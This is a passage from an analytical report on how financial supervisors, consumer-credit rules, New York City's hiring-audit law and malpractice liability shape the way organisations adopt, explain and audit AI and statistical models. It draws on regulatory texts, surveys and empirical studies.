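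Validation, the bankers' term for checking a model, has three parts. For the model that refused the applicant with missed payments and a low income, a validator would first examine conceptual soundness, or the quality of the design. The developers would have to document why they chose this method and these inputs, and compare them with alternatives. The validator might also change an input slightly to see whether the score jumps by a large amount, which can mean that the model is unstable.

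Ongoing monitoring begins once the bank starts using the model. Staff look for errors in the data and changes in the bank's customers, and they track overrides. If loan officers often overrule the model and turn out to be right, it probably needs revising.

Outcomes analysis compares the model's forecasts with what happened. Suppose the model predicts that 4% of 1,000 borrowers will default. If they default independently, the bank should expect about 40 defaults, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.04 × 0.96) ≈ 6.2. In 95% of such groups, the number would fall between about 28 and 52, so the bank should investigate if it sees 60. Many borrowers default together in a recession, so the range would have to be wider.

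A black-box model can pass outcomes analysis as easily as a scorecard can, because the only thing the test needs from the model is its forecasts. A review of conceptual soundness is harder for a black-box model to pass, because developers have to show that the design makes sense.

Under the 2011 guidance, banks were to use validators with no stake in the result and reject models with faults too severe to fix. The Federal Reserve and OCC also suggested judging validators' influence by how often their work had led the bank to change a model or its use. This was, in effect, a test of whether validation had reached the fourth degree of adoption, where a finding can change a decision. Prediction 3 is that tools are adopted only on paper when the reviewer cannot check their substance. A bank's validators can rerun the tests, so their findings should change decisions more often than a report to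 an outsider does. This is hard to check because US supervisors keep their examinations of individual banks confidential.

### The 2026 replacement

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps effective challenge and the three parts of validation but is less demanding.

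| | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | All, with less work for small banks that use few models | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets |
| Review of each model | At least once a year | As often as suits the model |
| Validators | No part in developing or using the model | Independent enough to be objective; rigour counts for more than organisational structure |
| Checking the design | Documented reasons for the method and inputs, compared with alternatives | For some models, interpretability measures or comparison with other models may be more practical than evaluating the theory |
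| Generative AI and AI agents | No separate treatment | Outside the guidance |

The biggest change is that the agencies say they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow the new guidance, although they can still act if poor management of models breaks the law or makes a bank unsafe. A footnote links this promise to the agencies' existing regulations on guidance, so the legal position may have changed less than the tone.

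The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, also withdrew 1997 guidance on credit scoring, a 2021 statement on models that banks use to comply with money-laundering rules, and a 2021 handbook instructing examiners to consider whether a bank's risk ratings for AI models took explainability into account. The agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including the generative systems they left out.

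The new wording on interpretability measures may make black-box models easier to defend. Under the old text, developers had to justify a model's theoretical construction. A bank can now argue that SHAP plots are a more practical check. If organisations prefer tools with a standard output (prediction 2), many banks will make that argument.

### The duty to give reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to tell refused applicants the principal reasons for the refusal or how to obtain them. According to courts and Congress, this duty is mainly meant to discourage discrimination and to help applicants improve their credit or correct mistakes. Citing "internal standards" or a failure to reach the qualifying score does not satisfy the requirement.

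*Comment for 1002.9* is the official interpretation of the rule by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one. No fixed number is required, but the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help. Lenders need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a letter can say "length of residence" without adding that it was too short.

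In a 2022 circular, *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions*, the CFPB applied these rules to black-box models. Lenders could not use a complex algorithm if it prevented them from giving specific and accurate reasons for adverse decisions, and not understanding their own model was no defence. The CFPB added in a note that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders had to be able to validate those approximations, which might be impossible with less interpretable models. A second circular, 2023-03, barred lenders from relying on the CFPB's sample checklist when none of the reasons on it was accurate.

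The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars among the 67 guidance documents that the agency withdrew on 12 May 2025. According to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), the CFPB did not question their content and gave a new policy against issuing guidance as its general reason. The Act, the regulation and the official interpretation still require accurate reasons, but lenders no longer have the explicit warning that a SHAP report might not be good enough.

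A later change to Regulation B affects a different kind of tool. From 21 July 2026, the regulation no longer supports disparate-impact claims, according to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026). In such a claim, a borrower argues that a policy disproportionately harms a protected group, even if the lender did not intend it. None of the three main changes concerned the duty to give reasons for refusals.

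Two of the predictions imply opposite changes in how lenders test for group differences. Prediction 1, that organisations choose tools to suit reviewers who can impose consequences, implies that lenders will spend less on this testing because one reviewer has stopped asking about such differences. Prediction 4, that organisations avoid tools whose findings create legal exposure, implies that they will test more freely because an unwelcome result now carries less legal risk. Other discrimination laws may still apply, which would weaken both effects. A count of lenders' fairness tests before and after July 2026 would show which effect was stronger.

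### Three letters to one applicant

Suppose the bank had assessed the same applicant with a scorecard that covers payment history, income and use of available credit, and the applicant had scored 95 against a pass mark of 150. The CFPB accepts two ways of choosing the reasons for the denial. The bank can choose the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for applicants who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants.

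| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 30 | 58 | 28 | 66 | 36 |
| Income | 25 | 35 | 10 | 55 | 30 |
| Use of credit | 40 | 59 | 19 | 62 | 22 |
| Total | 95 | 152 | 57 | 183 | 88 |

If the bank gives two reasons, the first method selects payment history and use of credit, and the second selects payment history and income. Both letters describe the same decision accurately, but they would lead the applicant to work on different things.

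The third letter comes from the complex model in the earlier example, which used only missed payments and income. Their Shapley shares of the extra risk were 0.14 and 0.10, so the letter would list missed payments first and income second. It cannot list use of credit, because the model did not use it.

For a scorecard, SHAP and the CFPB's methods give the same result. A scorecard adds up points, so learning the applicant's income changes the expected total by the same amount whatever else the bank knows. If the analyst fills in unknown inputs from all applicants, the Shapley share for income is

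φ(income) = 25 − 55 = −30,

which is the shortfall in the last column with a minus sign. Filling them in from people who just passed gives 25 − 35 = −10, as in the first method. SHAP therefore extends a calculation that US lenders already had permission to use, which may have made it easier for them to accept.

The match breaks down when inputs interact. In the complex model, the number of points low income adds depends on whether it is counted first or second, so there is no single number to compare with an average. The CFPB allows other methods whose results are "substantially similar" to those of its two examples, but neither example can be applied directly to such a model. A lender who uses SHAP here is therefore making a legal as well as a technical judgement that its results are similar enough.

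The letter also leaves out the interaction between the two facts. Separately, they would have raised the risk by 0.10 and 0.06, but together they raised it by 0.24, so a third of the increase came from the combination. An applicant who reads "missed payments, income" cannot tell this, and the rule does not require the bank to explain it. This fits prediction 1, since the bank can satisfy its regulator and leave the applicant with little to act on.

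### Interpretable models from the checking department

Some bank staff responded to supervision by designing models that are easier to check. Sudjianto and Zhang describe several that they helped to develop in *Designing Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning Models* (2021). They worked in model risk at Wells Fargo, a large US bank, but wrote in a personal capacity. They argue that black-box models with separate explanations can be harder to defend to regulators, and they cite SR 11-7 and the OCC's 2021 handbook.

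One of the models, GAMI-Net, is a neural network built so that its output is a sum:

score = constant + Σ hⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ).

Each h is a curve showing the effect of one input, and each f is a surface showing how two inputs interact. The designers limit the number of curves and surfaces so that a validator can inspect them all. Missed payments and low income would have their own surface, where the validator could see the extra risk from the combination, which a Shapley calculation divides between the two inputs.

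Another approach makes an ordinary neural network readable. Many networks consist of units that output zero until their input passes a threshold and then rise in a straight line. A network with one such unit might calculate

risk score = 0.2 + 0.1 × max(0, missed payments − 1).

For people with no more than one missed payment, the unit is off and the score is 0.2. Each missed payment after the first adds 0.1. Larger networks also reduce to a linear formula once the validator knows which units are on for a particular borrower, and the validator can read the formula's exact coefficients.

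Sudjianto and Zhang applied a network of ten units in two layers to mortgages. Each pattern of on and off units has its own formula, so a validator could face up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 formulas. The designers simplify the network to reduce that number. A validator can then check, for example, that a lower credit rating always raises the predicted risk, as bankers expect.

The designers supplied most of the evidence that these models are accurate and easy to interpret, including their own star ratings for interpretability. The mortgage sample had 8,000 defaults and 8,000 non-defaults, although fewer than 1% of cases in the original data were defaults. Results from this sample illustrate the method but provide little evidence of how the network would perform in everyday lending.

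The work does show that some people inside a bank wanted more than SHAP, a free explanation tool that was already available. They worked on new kinds of model that they thought would hold up better under regulators' scrutiny. This counts against prediction 5, that tools spread because they are cheap or useful, whatever reviewers ask for. But the designers also thought their models made better products, so satisfying regulators was not their only motive.

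*Model Validation Practice in Banking*, a later guide by Sudjianto and Zhang (2024), treats interpretability as part of conceptual soundness. It recommends inputs that a banker would recognise, such as the debt-to-income ratio, and inputs whose effect always runs in the same direction. Sudjianto had by then moved to H2O.ai, which sells machine-learning software. The guide describes what experienced validators recommend, and ordinary practice may be less thorough.

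### Attaching SHAP to a complex model

Other developers keep the complex model and add an explanation. *SHARC* (Vadrevu, 2026) does this for a model that helps set a bank's capital, the money it must hold against losses. The model uses Gaussian process regression, a flexible method that has no simple formula for a supervisor to read. Vadrevu says a main barrier to its adoption is the difficulty of explaining its outputs to supervisors, and presents SHAP as the solution.

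Much of the case for SHAP rests on matching its mathematical properties to supervisors' demands. For instance, its shares add up to the model's output, so no part of the capital figure remains unexplained. This is the appeal of a standard output described in prediction 2. But attributions that add up can still mislead. In one mortality model, body mass index received a share of the credit even though the model never used it.

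Vadrevu's method also leaves part of the model unexplained. The Gaussian process first predicts an average return and a volatility for each stock market index, and a second calculation turns these predictions into a capital figure. Vadrevu applies SHAP only to the second step, so a supervisor can see that a predicted fall in European stocks raised the capital requirement, but not why the Gaussian process predicted the fall. The main check was that the markets with the largest simulated losses were assigned the largest shares of the capital figure. This supports the arithmetic but does not show how the Gaussian process makes its predictions. If a supervisor accepted the report as an explanation of the whole model, the report would satisfy the demand for an explanation without fully providing one.

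### What UK firms report

The best survey evidence comes from the United Kingdom, where firms answer to different supervisors. For *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers, collected responses from 118 firms about their use of AI. The sample included 50 UK banks, 19 insurers and 18 international banks.

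| Finding in 2024 | Share |
|---|---|
| Firms already using AI | 75% |
| AI-using firms with some explanation method | 81% |
| Use of feature importance, a general ranking of inputs | 72% |
| Use of Shapley values | 64% |
| Firms reporting complete understanding of their AI | 34% |
| Firms reporting only partial understanding | 46% |

The last two figures also include firms that were planning to use AI. More than half of firms used three or more explanation methods. The survey did not establish whether firms ran the methods on every model, showed anyone the results or changed any decisions because of them, so it can't distinguish firms that had only tried SHAP from firms whose validators relied on it.

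The firms were also reporting to their own regulators, so they may have wanted to look careful even though the published results are anonymous. This makes it more striking that only about a third claimed to understand their systems completely. Most firms evidently did not think that having an explanation tool gave them full understanding.

The Bank of England and FCA attribute the partial understanding largely to models bought from other companies. These made up a third of AI uses in 2024, up from 17% in 2022. In the 2026 survey, they appeared in 53% of the systems that matter most to firms (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). A bank can't rebuild a supplier's secret model as a scorecard, but it can run the model many times to calculate Shapley values. As banks buy more of their AI, post-hoc explanation may become the only kind available,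 even if their validators would prefer another.

### Rules or data

Banks appear to have responded to supervision most often by attaching explanations to complex models, though there are also signs that some built interpretable models or used less machine learning. In the 2024 survey, gradient boosting, which combines many decision trees, was the most popular kind of model, accounting for 32% of AI uses. Since 64% of firms used Shapley values, complex models with attributions attached must be fairly common.

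The evidence that supervision reduced the use of machine learning comes mainly from what bankers say. Sudjianto and Zhang write that a major obstacle to using deep neural networks in credit risk is the difficulty of checking their design. *Banks fear Fed crackdown on AI models*, a report in the trade publication Risk.net, describes fears that a request for information from US regulators could lead to rules that stifle new models. The project managers whom Evite and colleagues interviewed in 2025 believed that European supervisors ruled out black boxes in decision-making.

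Total adoption has nevertheless risen quickly. The share of UK firms using AI grew from 58% in 2022 to 75% in 2024, and *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026) gives the latest figure as 86%. Much of this growth may be outside the decisions that supervisors watch most closely. In 2024, firms rated 62% of their AI uses as low importance, and the largest group was in operations and IT.

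Banks' data could explain much of the same pattern, even without any rules. Credit files are noisy tables, and simple models do well on them, as Hoadley's scorecard showed a decade before SR 11-7. Gradient boosting is popular for tabular data even in industries with no bank examiners. Lenders might therefore have avoided deep neural networks even if nobody had asked them to explain their models.

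Foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, made up 17% of AI uses in 2024. Firms rated 12% of these uses as highly important, compared with 16% of all AI uses. The difference is consistent with supervision keeping the least explainable models away from important decisions, but it is small, and worries about reliability could also explain it.

Comparing banks with nonbank lenders would help show whether supervision affects which models lenders use. Both must explain why they refuse credit, but only banks have bank examiners. If the two groups had similar data and nonbank lenders used more black-box models, bank examination would be a likely cause of the difference. Comparing US lenders before and after they had to give reasons would help less, because that duty is older than most machine learning in lending.

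The 2026 guidance allows another test of why banks use SHAP. Banks must still have reasons for every loan they refuse, but this requirement doesn't apply to many of their models, such as those that forecast trading losses. The software has not changed, and the agencies have said they will not criticise banks for departing from the guidance. If banks stop running SHAP on the trading models but keep it on the lending models, they were probably using it to satisfy reviewers. If they keep it on both, that would support prediction 5, although Power's work on audit trails suggests that staff may also carry on out of habit.

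## Compulsory bias audits in New York hiring

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use software to screen job applicants to publish an independent audit of it every year. The city has mostly waited for complaints before checking anything, but because the audits are public, researchers have been able to count and read them. By contrast, US bank supervisors can question the staff who build and check a model, but they keep their findings confidential.

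### Which tools the law covers

The City Council passed the law in 2021, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote and enforces the detailed rules. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* explains that the law bars an employer from using a covered tool unless an auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received notice.

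*Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a briefing by the law firm DLA Piper, sets out which tools the law covers. The software must use machine learning, statistics or similar methods, and it must "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the enforcing department's rules, a tool does this only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions.

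| Employer | Use of the score | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Rejects everyone below 60 and considers nothing else | Yes |
| B | Score counts for 40%, interview 30%, experience 30% | Yes |
| C | Score counts for 30%, interview 40%, experience 30% | No |
| D | A recruiter decides, but a low score can overturn the decision | Yes |

Employer B could escape the law by moving ten percentage points of weight from the score to the interview, and no applicant would see the change. In *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) attribute this narrow scope to industry lobbying. They read the 46 public comments on the final draft of the rules and found that civil society groups often wanted to drop the "substantially assist" test, because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry groups wanted to keep it, and the department did.

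Employers must get the audit, although most rent their tools from vendors, who hold much of the data. An employer that breaks the law faces a penalty of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation could cost up to $547,500 a year. The law does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one job advertisement or one applicant. Job seekers cannot sue under the law. The law does not require an employer to fix a tool or stop using it, whatever the audit finds.

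### The impact ratio

The auditor has to calculate how often the tool selects people of each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate.

| Group | Applied | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 | 40 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Women | 100 | 30 | 0.30 | 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75 |

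Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally regard an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of disparate impact, which requires no intent to discriminate. Local Law 144 does not mention the rule or set a minimum ratio. The ratio also ignores sample size. Even if the tool treated men and women identically, chance alone would produce a ratio below 0.8 in roughly one of every seven groups of 200 applicants.

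For tools that score people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. This can hide a gap among the top scorers. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 14 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.06 / 0.14, or 0.43. The employer can publish the first ratio without ever calculating the second.

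### Few published audits

Soon after the law took effect, Fleischer-Black reported in *NYC AI Audit Law* that he had found public results from only five companies. In a larger search in the autumn of 2023, described in *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students look for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The students searched as a job applicant might, on the employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. In the final count, 18 employers had audits, 13 had notices, and only 11 had both.

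The sample was mainly employers that hire Cornell graduates. The researchers also added employers whose audits they had found in a pilot study, so the share of all New York employers with a public audit may well be below the 5% they report. They probably undercounted the notices in the sample, because the students did not apply for jobs and so couldn't see notices sent only to applicants.

A missing audit does not show that an employer broke the law. The employer may have no covered tool, may never have heard of the law, may have posted the audit somewhere hard to find, or may have commissioned one and kept the result private. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the 391 employers used covered tools, so outsiders cannot calculate the compliance rate. The 18 audits would mean 90% compliance if 20 employers used covered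 tools, but 9% if 200 did.

The researchers also had Consumer Reports write to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and nobody could check whether they were right. One employer had published an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law did not cover its tool.

Another employer said it had stopped using its tools for New York jobs to comply. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* also reports that some employers stopped using the tools even though nobody was enforcing the law. Applicants may not have benefited, because employers do not have to audit the human recruiters who take over.

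### A new market for auditors

Groves and colleagues invited 42 people to discuss the new audit business and interviewed 17 between July 2023 and January 2024. The participants disagreed about what an auditor was. Some calculated the ratios and wrote the report, and some also advised the client on how to reduce bias. Others prepared companies for an audit, as Power's theory of auditing would lead us to expect, and others certified that someone else had done an audit properly.

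US law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Local Law 144 requires only that the auditor have no financial stake in the tool or the employer. Many participants audited companies they already had a relationship with, and some employers considered another of their own departments independent enough to do the audit. Two participants said consulting on responsible AI paid better than the audit, so an auditor may have reason to stay on good terms with the client.

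Auditors also had trouble getting data, because vendors worried about trade secrets and their non-disclosure agreements with employers sometimes blocked access. P14 said the official guidance barely covered how to choose a sample, and that an auditor acting in bad faith could easily pick rows that gave "stellar results". One client had no data on gender and assumed half its applicants were women.

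Still, P2 described clients who withheld data at first but gave full access once the early results showed a possible problem. P14 said the law had led clients to think about responsible AI and adopt the field's language. These accounts come from people who sell audits and related advice, and the study did not interview the clients to check them.

### What 116 audits contain

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 44 reports from 31 organisations, including some vendors, covering 116 audits of particular tools and jobs. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had a report.

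At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. Wright and colleagues found that only 2% to 4% of the ratios in their smaller collection were below 0.8 (the paper's own figures are slightly inconsistent). These findings can both be true because an audit contains many ratios. If an audit reports 20 ratios and each independently has a 4% chance of falling below 0.8, the chance of at least one low ratio is 1 − 0.96²⁰, or 56%. Real ratios are not independent, so this calculation is only an illustration.

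Missing data makes the published ratios less certain. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues assumed that all the unidentified applicants belonged to the group in question. If *a* people in the group applied, *s* of them were selected and *x* applicants are unidentified, then

s / (a + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (a + x).

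Adding 20 applicants of unknown sex to the example of 100 men and 100 women could change the impact ratio for women. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 30/120, or 0.25. If it selected them all, the rate would be 50/120, or 0.42. With the men's rate still at 0.40, the impact ratio would be 0.63 in the first case and 1.04 in the second.

With bounds of this kind, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that unidentified applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants resembled the identified ones in race and sex, the figure fell to 28%.

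Some audits had more basic faults. About 16% of the reports used test data instead of records of real applicants, and at least one auditor produced the scores with a random number generator, so the results had no connection to the tool. More than half of the audits included an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest group's rate, as the law requires. In 86% of the audits, the researchers could not find the date the employer began using the tool, which the law requires employers to disclose.

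Readers could also learn little about a particular employer from its audit. The law lets an auditor pool data from several companies that use the same tool, so an employer can post an audit that covers few of its own applicants. Employers often replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, which made it harder to see whether a tool had improved.

### Whether silence was the safer choice

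Wright and colleagues suggest that some employers commissioned audits and then withheld them on legal advice. An employer that publishes a low ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue for discrimination, while one that publishes nothing risks only a city fine. Wright and colleagues report that several auditors interviewed for a study by Groves and colleagues had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. They also found that one employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 in two categories. The employer did not answer their questions and may have stopped using the tool.

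The suggestion makes economic sense if the city rarely fines employers. Wright and colleagues cite a $365,000 federal discrimination settlement with iTutorGroup, whose software rejected older applicants. Suppose publishing a low ratio would raise an employer's chance of such a settlement by three percentage points, at an expected cost of $10,950. If an employer that doesn't publish has a 1% chance of the city's maximum annual fine for one violation, its expected fine is $5,475, so not publishing is cheaper. If the chance is 10%, the expected fine is $54,750, and publishing is cheaper.

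The probabilities are invented, and a large discrimination suit could cost far more than $365,000. But the example shows that the argument depends more on how likely the fine is than on its size. The iTutorGroup settlement was smaller than the maximum fine for a single violation over a full year, and it concerned age, which the required audits do not cover.

Gerchick and colleagues found low ratios in more than half of the published audits, which would be odd if lawyers routinely blocked the publication of such results. Some of those employers may have thought that a low ratio for a small group carried little risk, and employers with worse results may have stayed silent. Wright and colleagues say they cannot prove from their data that employers withheld unfavourable audits. Legal fear probably kept some audits private, but nobody knows how many.

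### The city's checks

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. Timko and Schmidt describe the review in detail in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI Consulting, which would benefit from stricter enforcement and produced about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.

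The department examined 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. DLA Piper reports that the department did not use its formal workbook for such reviews or consult the city's technology office, though it could have done both. The department's review covered only companies whose audits researchers had already found, so it could not identify employers that had published nothing.

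Complaints did not fill the gap. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. Even an applicant who reached the department would have needed to know how much weight the employer gave the tool's score.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it lacked the resources to do more than respond to complaints. It fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, including better reviews of published audits and demonstrations of the tools. It refused to look for violations that nobody had complained about, to study why complaints were so rare, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives the department no power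 to investigate on its own initiative. According to Timko and Schmidt, however, the Comptroller concluded that the department has this power but rarely uses it.

Samuel Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner in January 2026. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes early initiatives on hidden fees and hard-to-cancel subscriptions. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that by October Levine had outlined an AI strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws.

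WilmerHale's November briefing, *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), reports that the department has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division. The briefing names algorithmic decision-making as one of Levine's early priorities and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees. Employers therefore have more reason to expect an inspection than they did in 2023, but these changes will affect their decision about whether to stay silent only if the department starts to fine employers for missing audits.

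### Audits with a stronger enforcer

The European Union's Digital Services Act also makes audits compulsory, but under a stronger regulator. Very large online platforms and search engines must pay for a yearly independent audit of their compliance with the Act. The European Commission decides which services are large enough, mainly by whether they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so a platform can't exempt itself by describing its internal procedures differently. The Commission can also demand information and fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

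The Act also requires a platform to respond within a month if the auditor's opinion is not fully positive. The platform must report how it will carry out the recommendations or justify not doing so. In New York, an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and change nothing. But EU platforms also choose and pay their own auditors, so the Act does not remove the independence problem that Groves and colleagues describe. A strong enforcer can make companies commission audits and respond to them, but someone still has to check the quality of the audits.

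### Paper audits and real decisions

New York's experience gives only modest support to prediction 2, that organisations prefer a repeatable number or document to expert judgement. The law required employers to publish impact ratios, so the fact that they did is weak evidence of what they would have chosen. Stronger evidence is that almost no audits covered additional categories such as age or disability. In most of the interviews, auditors also said they had to address the four-fifths rule to satisfy clients, although the law doesn't contain it and many auditors thought it a flawed target. But many auditors miscalculated the impact ratio or used unsuitable data, so the number was often less standard than it looked.

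The evidence is stronger for prediction 3, that tools exist only on paper when the reviewer cannot check their substance. Audits based on random scores could satisfy a department that found one problem where the Comptroller found 17. But the department had a workbook and technical help available and did not use them, so the prediction needs a small amendment to cover reviewers who can check but do not, since the effect is much the same.

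The second half of prediction 3, that such tools do not change decisions, is harder to judge. None of the studies observed whether an audit led an employer to repair a tool or reconsider an applicant. The employers that dropped their tools did change how they hire, but in response to the audit requirement rather than an audit's findings.

Those employers are better evidence for prediction 4, that organisations avoid or hide findings that create legal exposure. The small number of published audits and the auditors' stories of withheld reports also support it. But the pattern has many exceptions, since some employers did publish low ratios, and null compliance rules out a firmer conclusion.

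More active enforcement could help explain why employers had not published audits. If the department starts to fine employers and many new audits appear, ratios much worse than those already public would suggest that employers had been withholding bad results, while similar ratios would suggest that most had ignored a law that nobody enforced.

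## Liability: doctors, judges, jurors and company lawyers

A New York employer that skips its bias audit risks a city fine. A radiologist who overlooks a tumour may have to answer to a jury, and so may the company whose software the radiologist used. Unlike most reviewers, jurors know from the start that someone was harmed, and they want to find out what the defendant knew at the time.

### Radiologists who could not ask the software why

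Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, spent more than 500 hours over ten months watching 40 radiologists at a large US teaching hospital work on over 1,000 cases. One department used an AI tool to look for lung cancer, another to look for breast cancer, and a third to estimate the maturity of children's bones. The radiologists formed their own opinion before looking at the tool's result, and in most cases the two differed. None of the tools provided reasons for its results.

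Only the lung radiologists regularly changed their diagnoses because of the tool. They zoomed in on each spot it had marked, adjusted the contrast and compared older scans until they could accept or overrule the tool. One radiologist rejected one of three unexpected marks and added the other two to the report. The breast radiologists usually glanced at the marks and dismissed them. The bone specialists looked again at the same x-ray and textbook, and seldom changed their minds.

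The lung tool was as opaque as the other two, so explanations can't account for the difference. Lebovitz and colleagues point instead to time, the other evidence available and whether the tool reduced the radiologists' doubts. The lung radiologists believed the tool caught things they missed, and they could check its marks in detailed scans. The breast radiologists had less than three minutes per patient, which would have left little time to read an explanation.

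The bone specialists might have used an explanation of the AI tool's output. They wondered aloud whether the tool was relying on the wrist, but the hospital's version did not include an existing method for highlighting the relevant parts of the x-ray. A leader of AI research at the hospital thought explanations were unnecessary as long as a tool performed well. But the radiologists had to answer for the diagnosis. One said, "at the end of the day, you're still responsible."

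Radiologists in all three departments carried this responsibility, so it doesn't explain why only one group engaged with its tool. The study did not examine legal risk. Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that requiring professionals to give reasons for overruling an AI result might lead them to examine these results more closely.

### A risk score that judges ignored

Pennsylvania's courts tried something close to the simple scorecards that Rudin recommends. *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) describes a tool that adds up points for facts such as age and earlier convictions. A defendant under 21 gets five points for age, one over 49 gets none, and the total runs from 0 to 18. If the total is low or high, the judge sees a suggestion on the form to seek additional information, usually a background report on the defendant. The tool was meant to help judges find people who could receive an alternative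 to the usual sentence.

Pruss interviewed 15 judges, along with probation officers and staff of the state's sentencing commission. Only two of the judges regularly looked at the recommendation, and neither could recall it affecting a decision to order a report. The commission's own figures showed no change in how often judges ordered reports. Pruss had approached 86 judges. Those who agreed to talk were probably more interested in such tools than most, so the others may have used the recommendation even less.

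Distrust of algorithms was a secondary reason. Many judges did not know where the recommendation appeared, and one phoned a supervisor during the interview to ask whether the tool existed. Judges also had settled habits about when to order the reports, and nearly half found the reports unhelpful. An earlier version of the tool would have shown them the defendant's score and how it compared with other people's, but the commission removed both after critics argued that the tool could reinforce racial bias. One judge said, "Show me the math." The model was simple enough for anyone to follow, but after the removal the form gave judges almost no information about it.

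A better explanation might have persuaded that judge, but it would not have made the background reports more useful. The state legislature had ordered the commission in 2010 to build the tool, and the finished version satisfied the legislature without affecting sentences. That fits prediction 3, that tools adopted for a reviewer who cannot check their substance do not change decisions. The judges could ignore the tool without answering to anyone, whereas a doctor who ignores an AI tool may face a lawsuit.

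### How jurors judge a doctor who overrules AI

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked a representative sample of about 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor treating ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a drug or five times as much, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. In every scenario, the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, so a higher rating means a lower risk of liability. The researchers analysed 1,356 responses after excluding people who failed comprehension checks.

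Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with US adults in 2023. They added a German sample because German courts rely heavily on judge-appointed medical experts.

| Average rating | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advised standard dose, doctor accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
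| AI advised standard dose, doctor rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| AI advised high dose, doctor accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| AI advised high dose, doctor rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| People | 1,356 | 1,202 | 1,358 | 248 |

(The article prints the German doctors' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip on a seven-point scale.)

In the first column, doctors who gave the standard dose scored 5.77 if the AI had recommended it and 4.55 if it had not, so agreeing with the AI raised the score by 1.22 points. Among doctors who agreed with the AI, those who gave the standard dose scored 0.68 points higher than those who gave the high dose. In 2020, agreeing with the AI therefore protected a doctor more than giving the standard dose did, even though the AI's advice had turned out badly.

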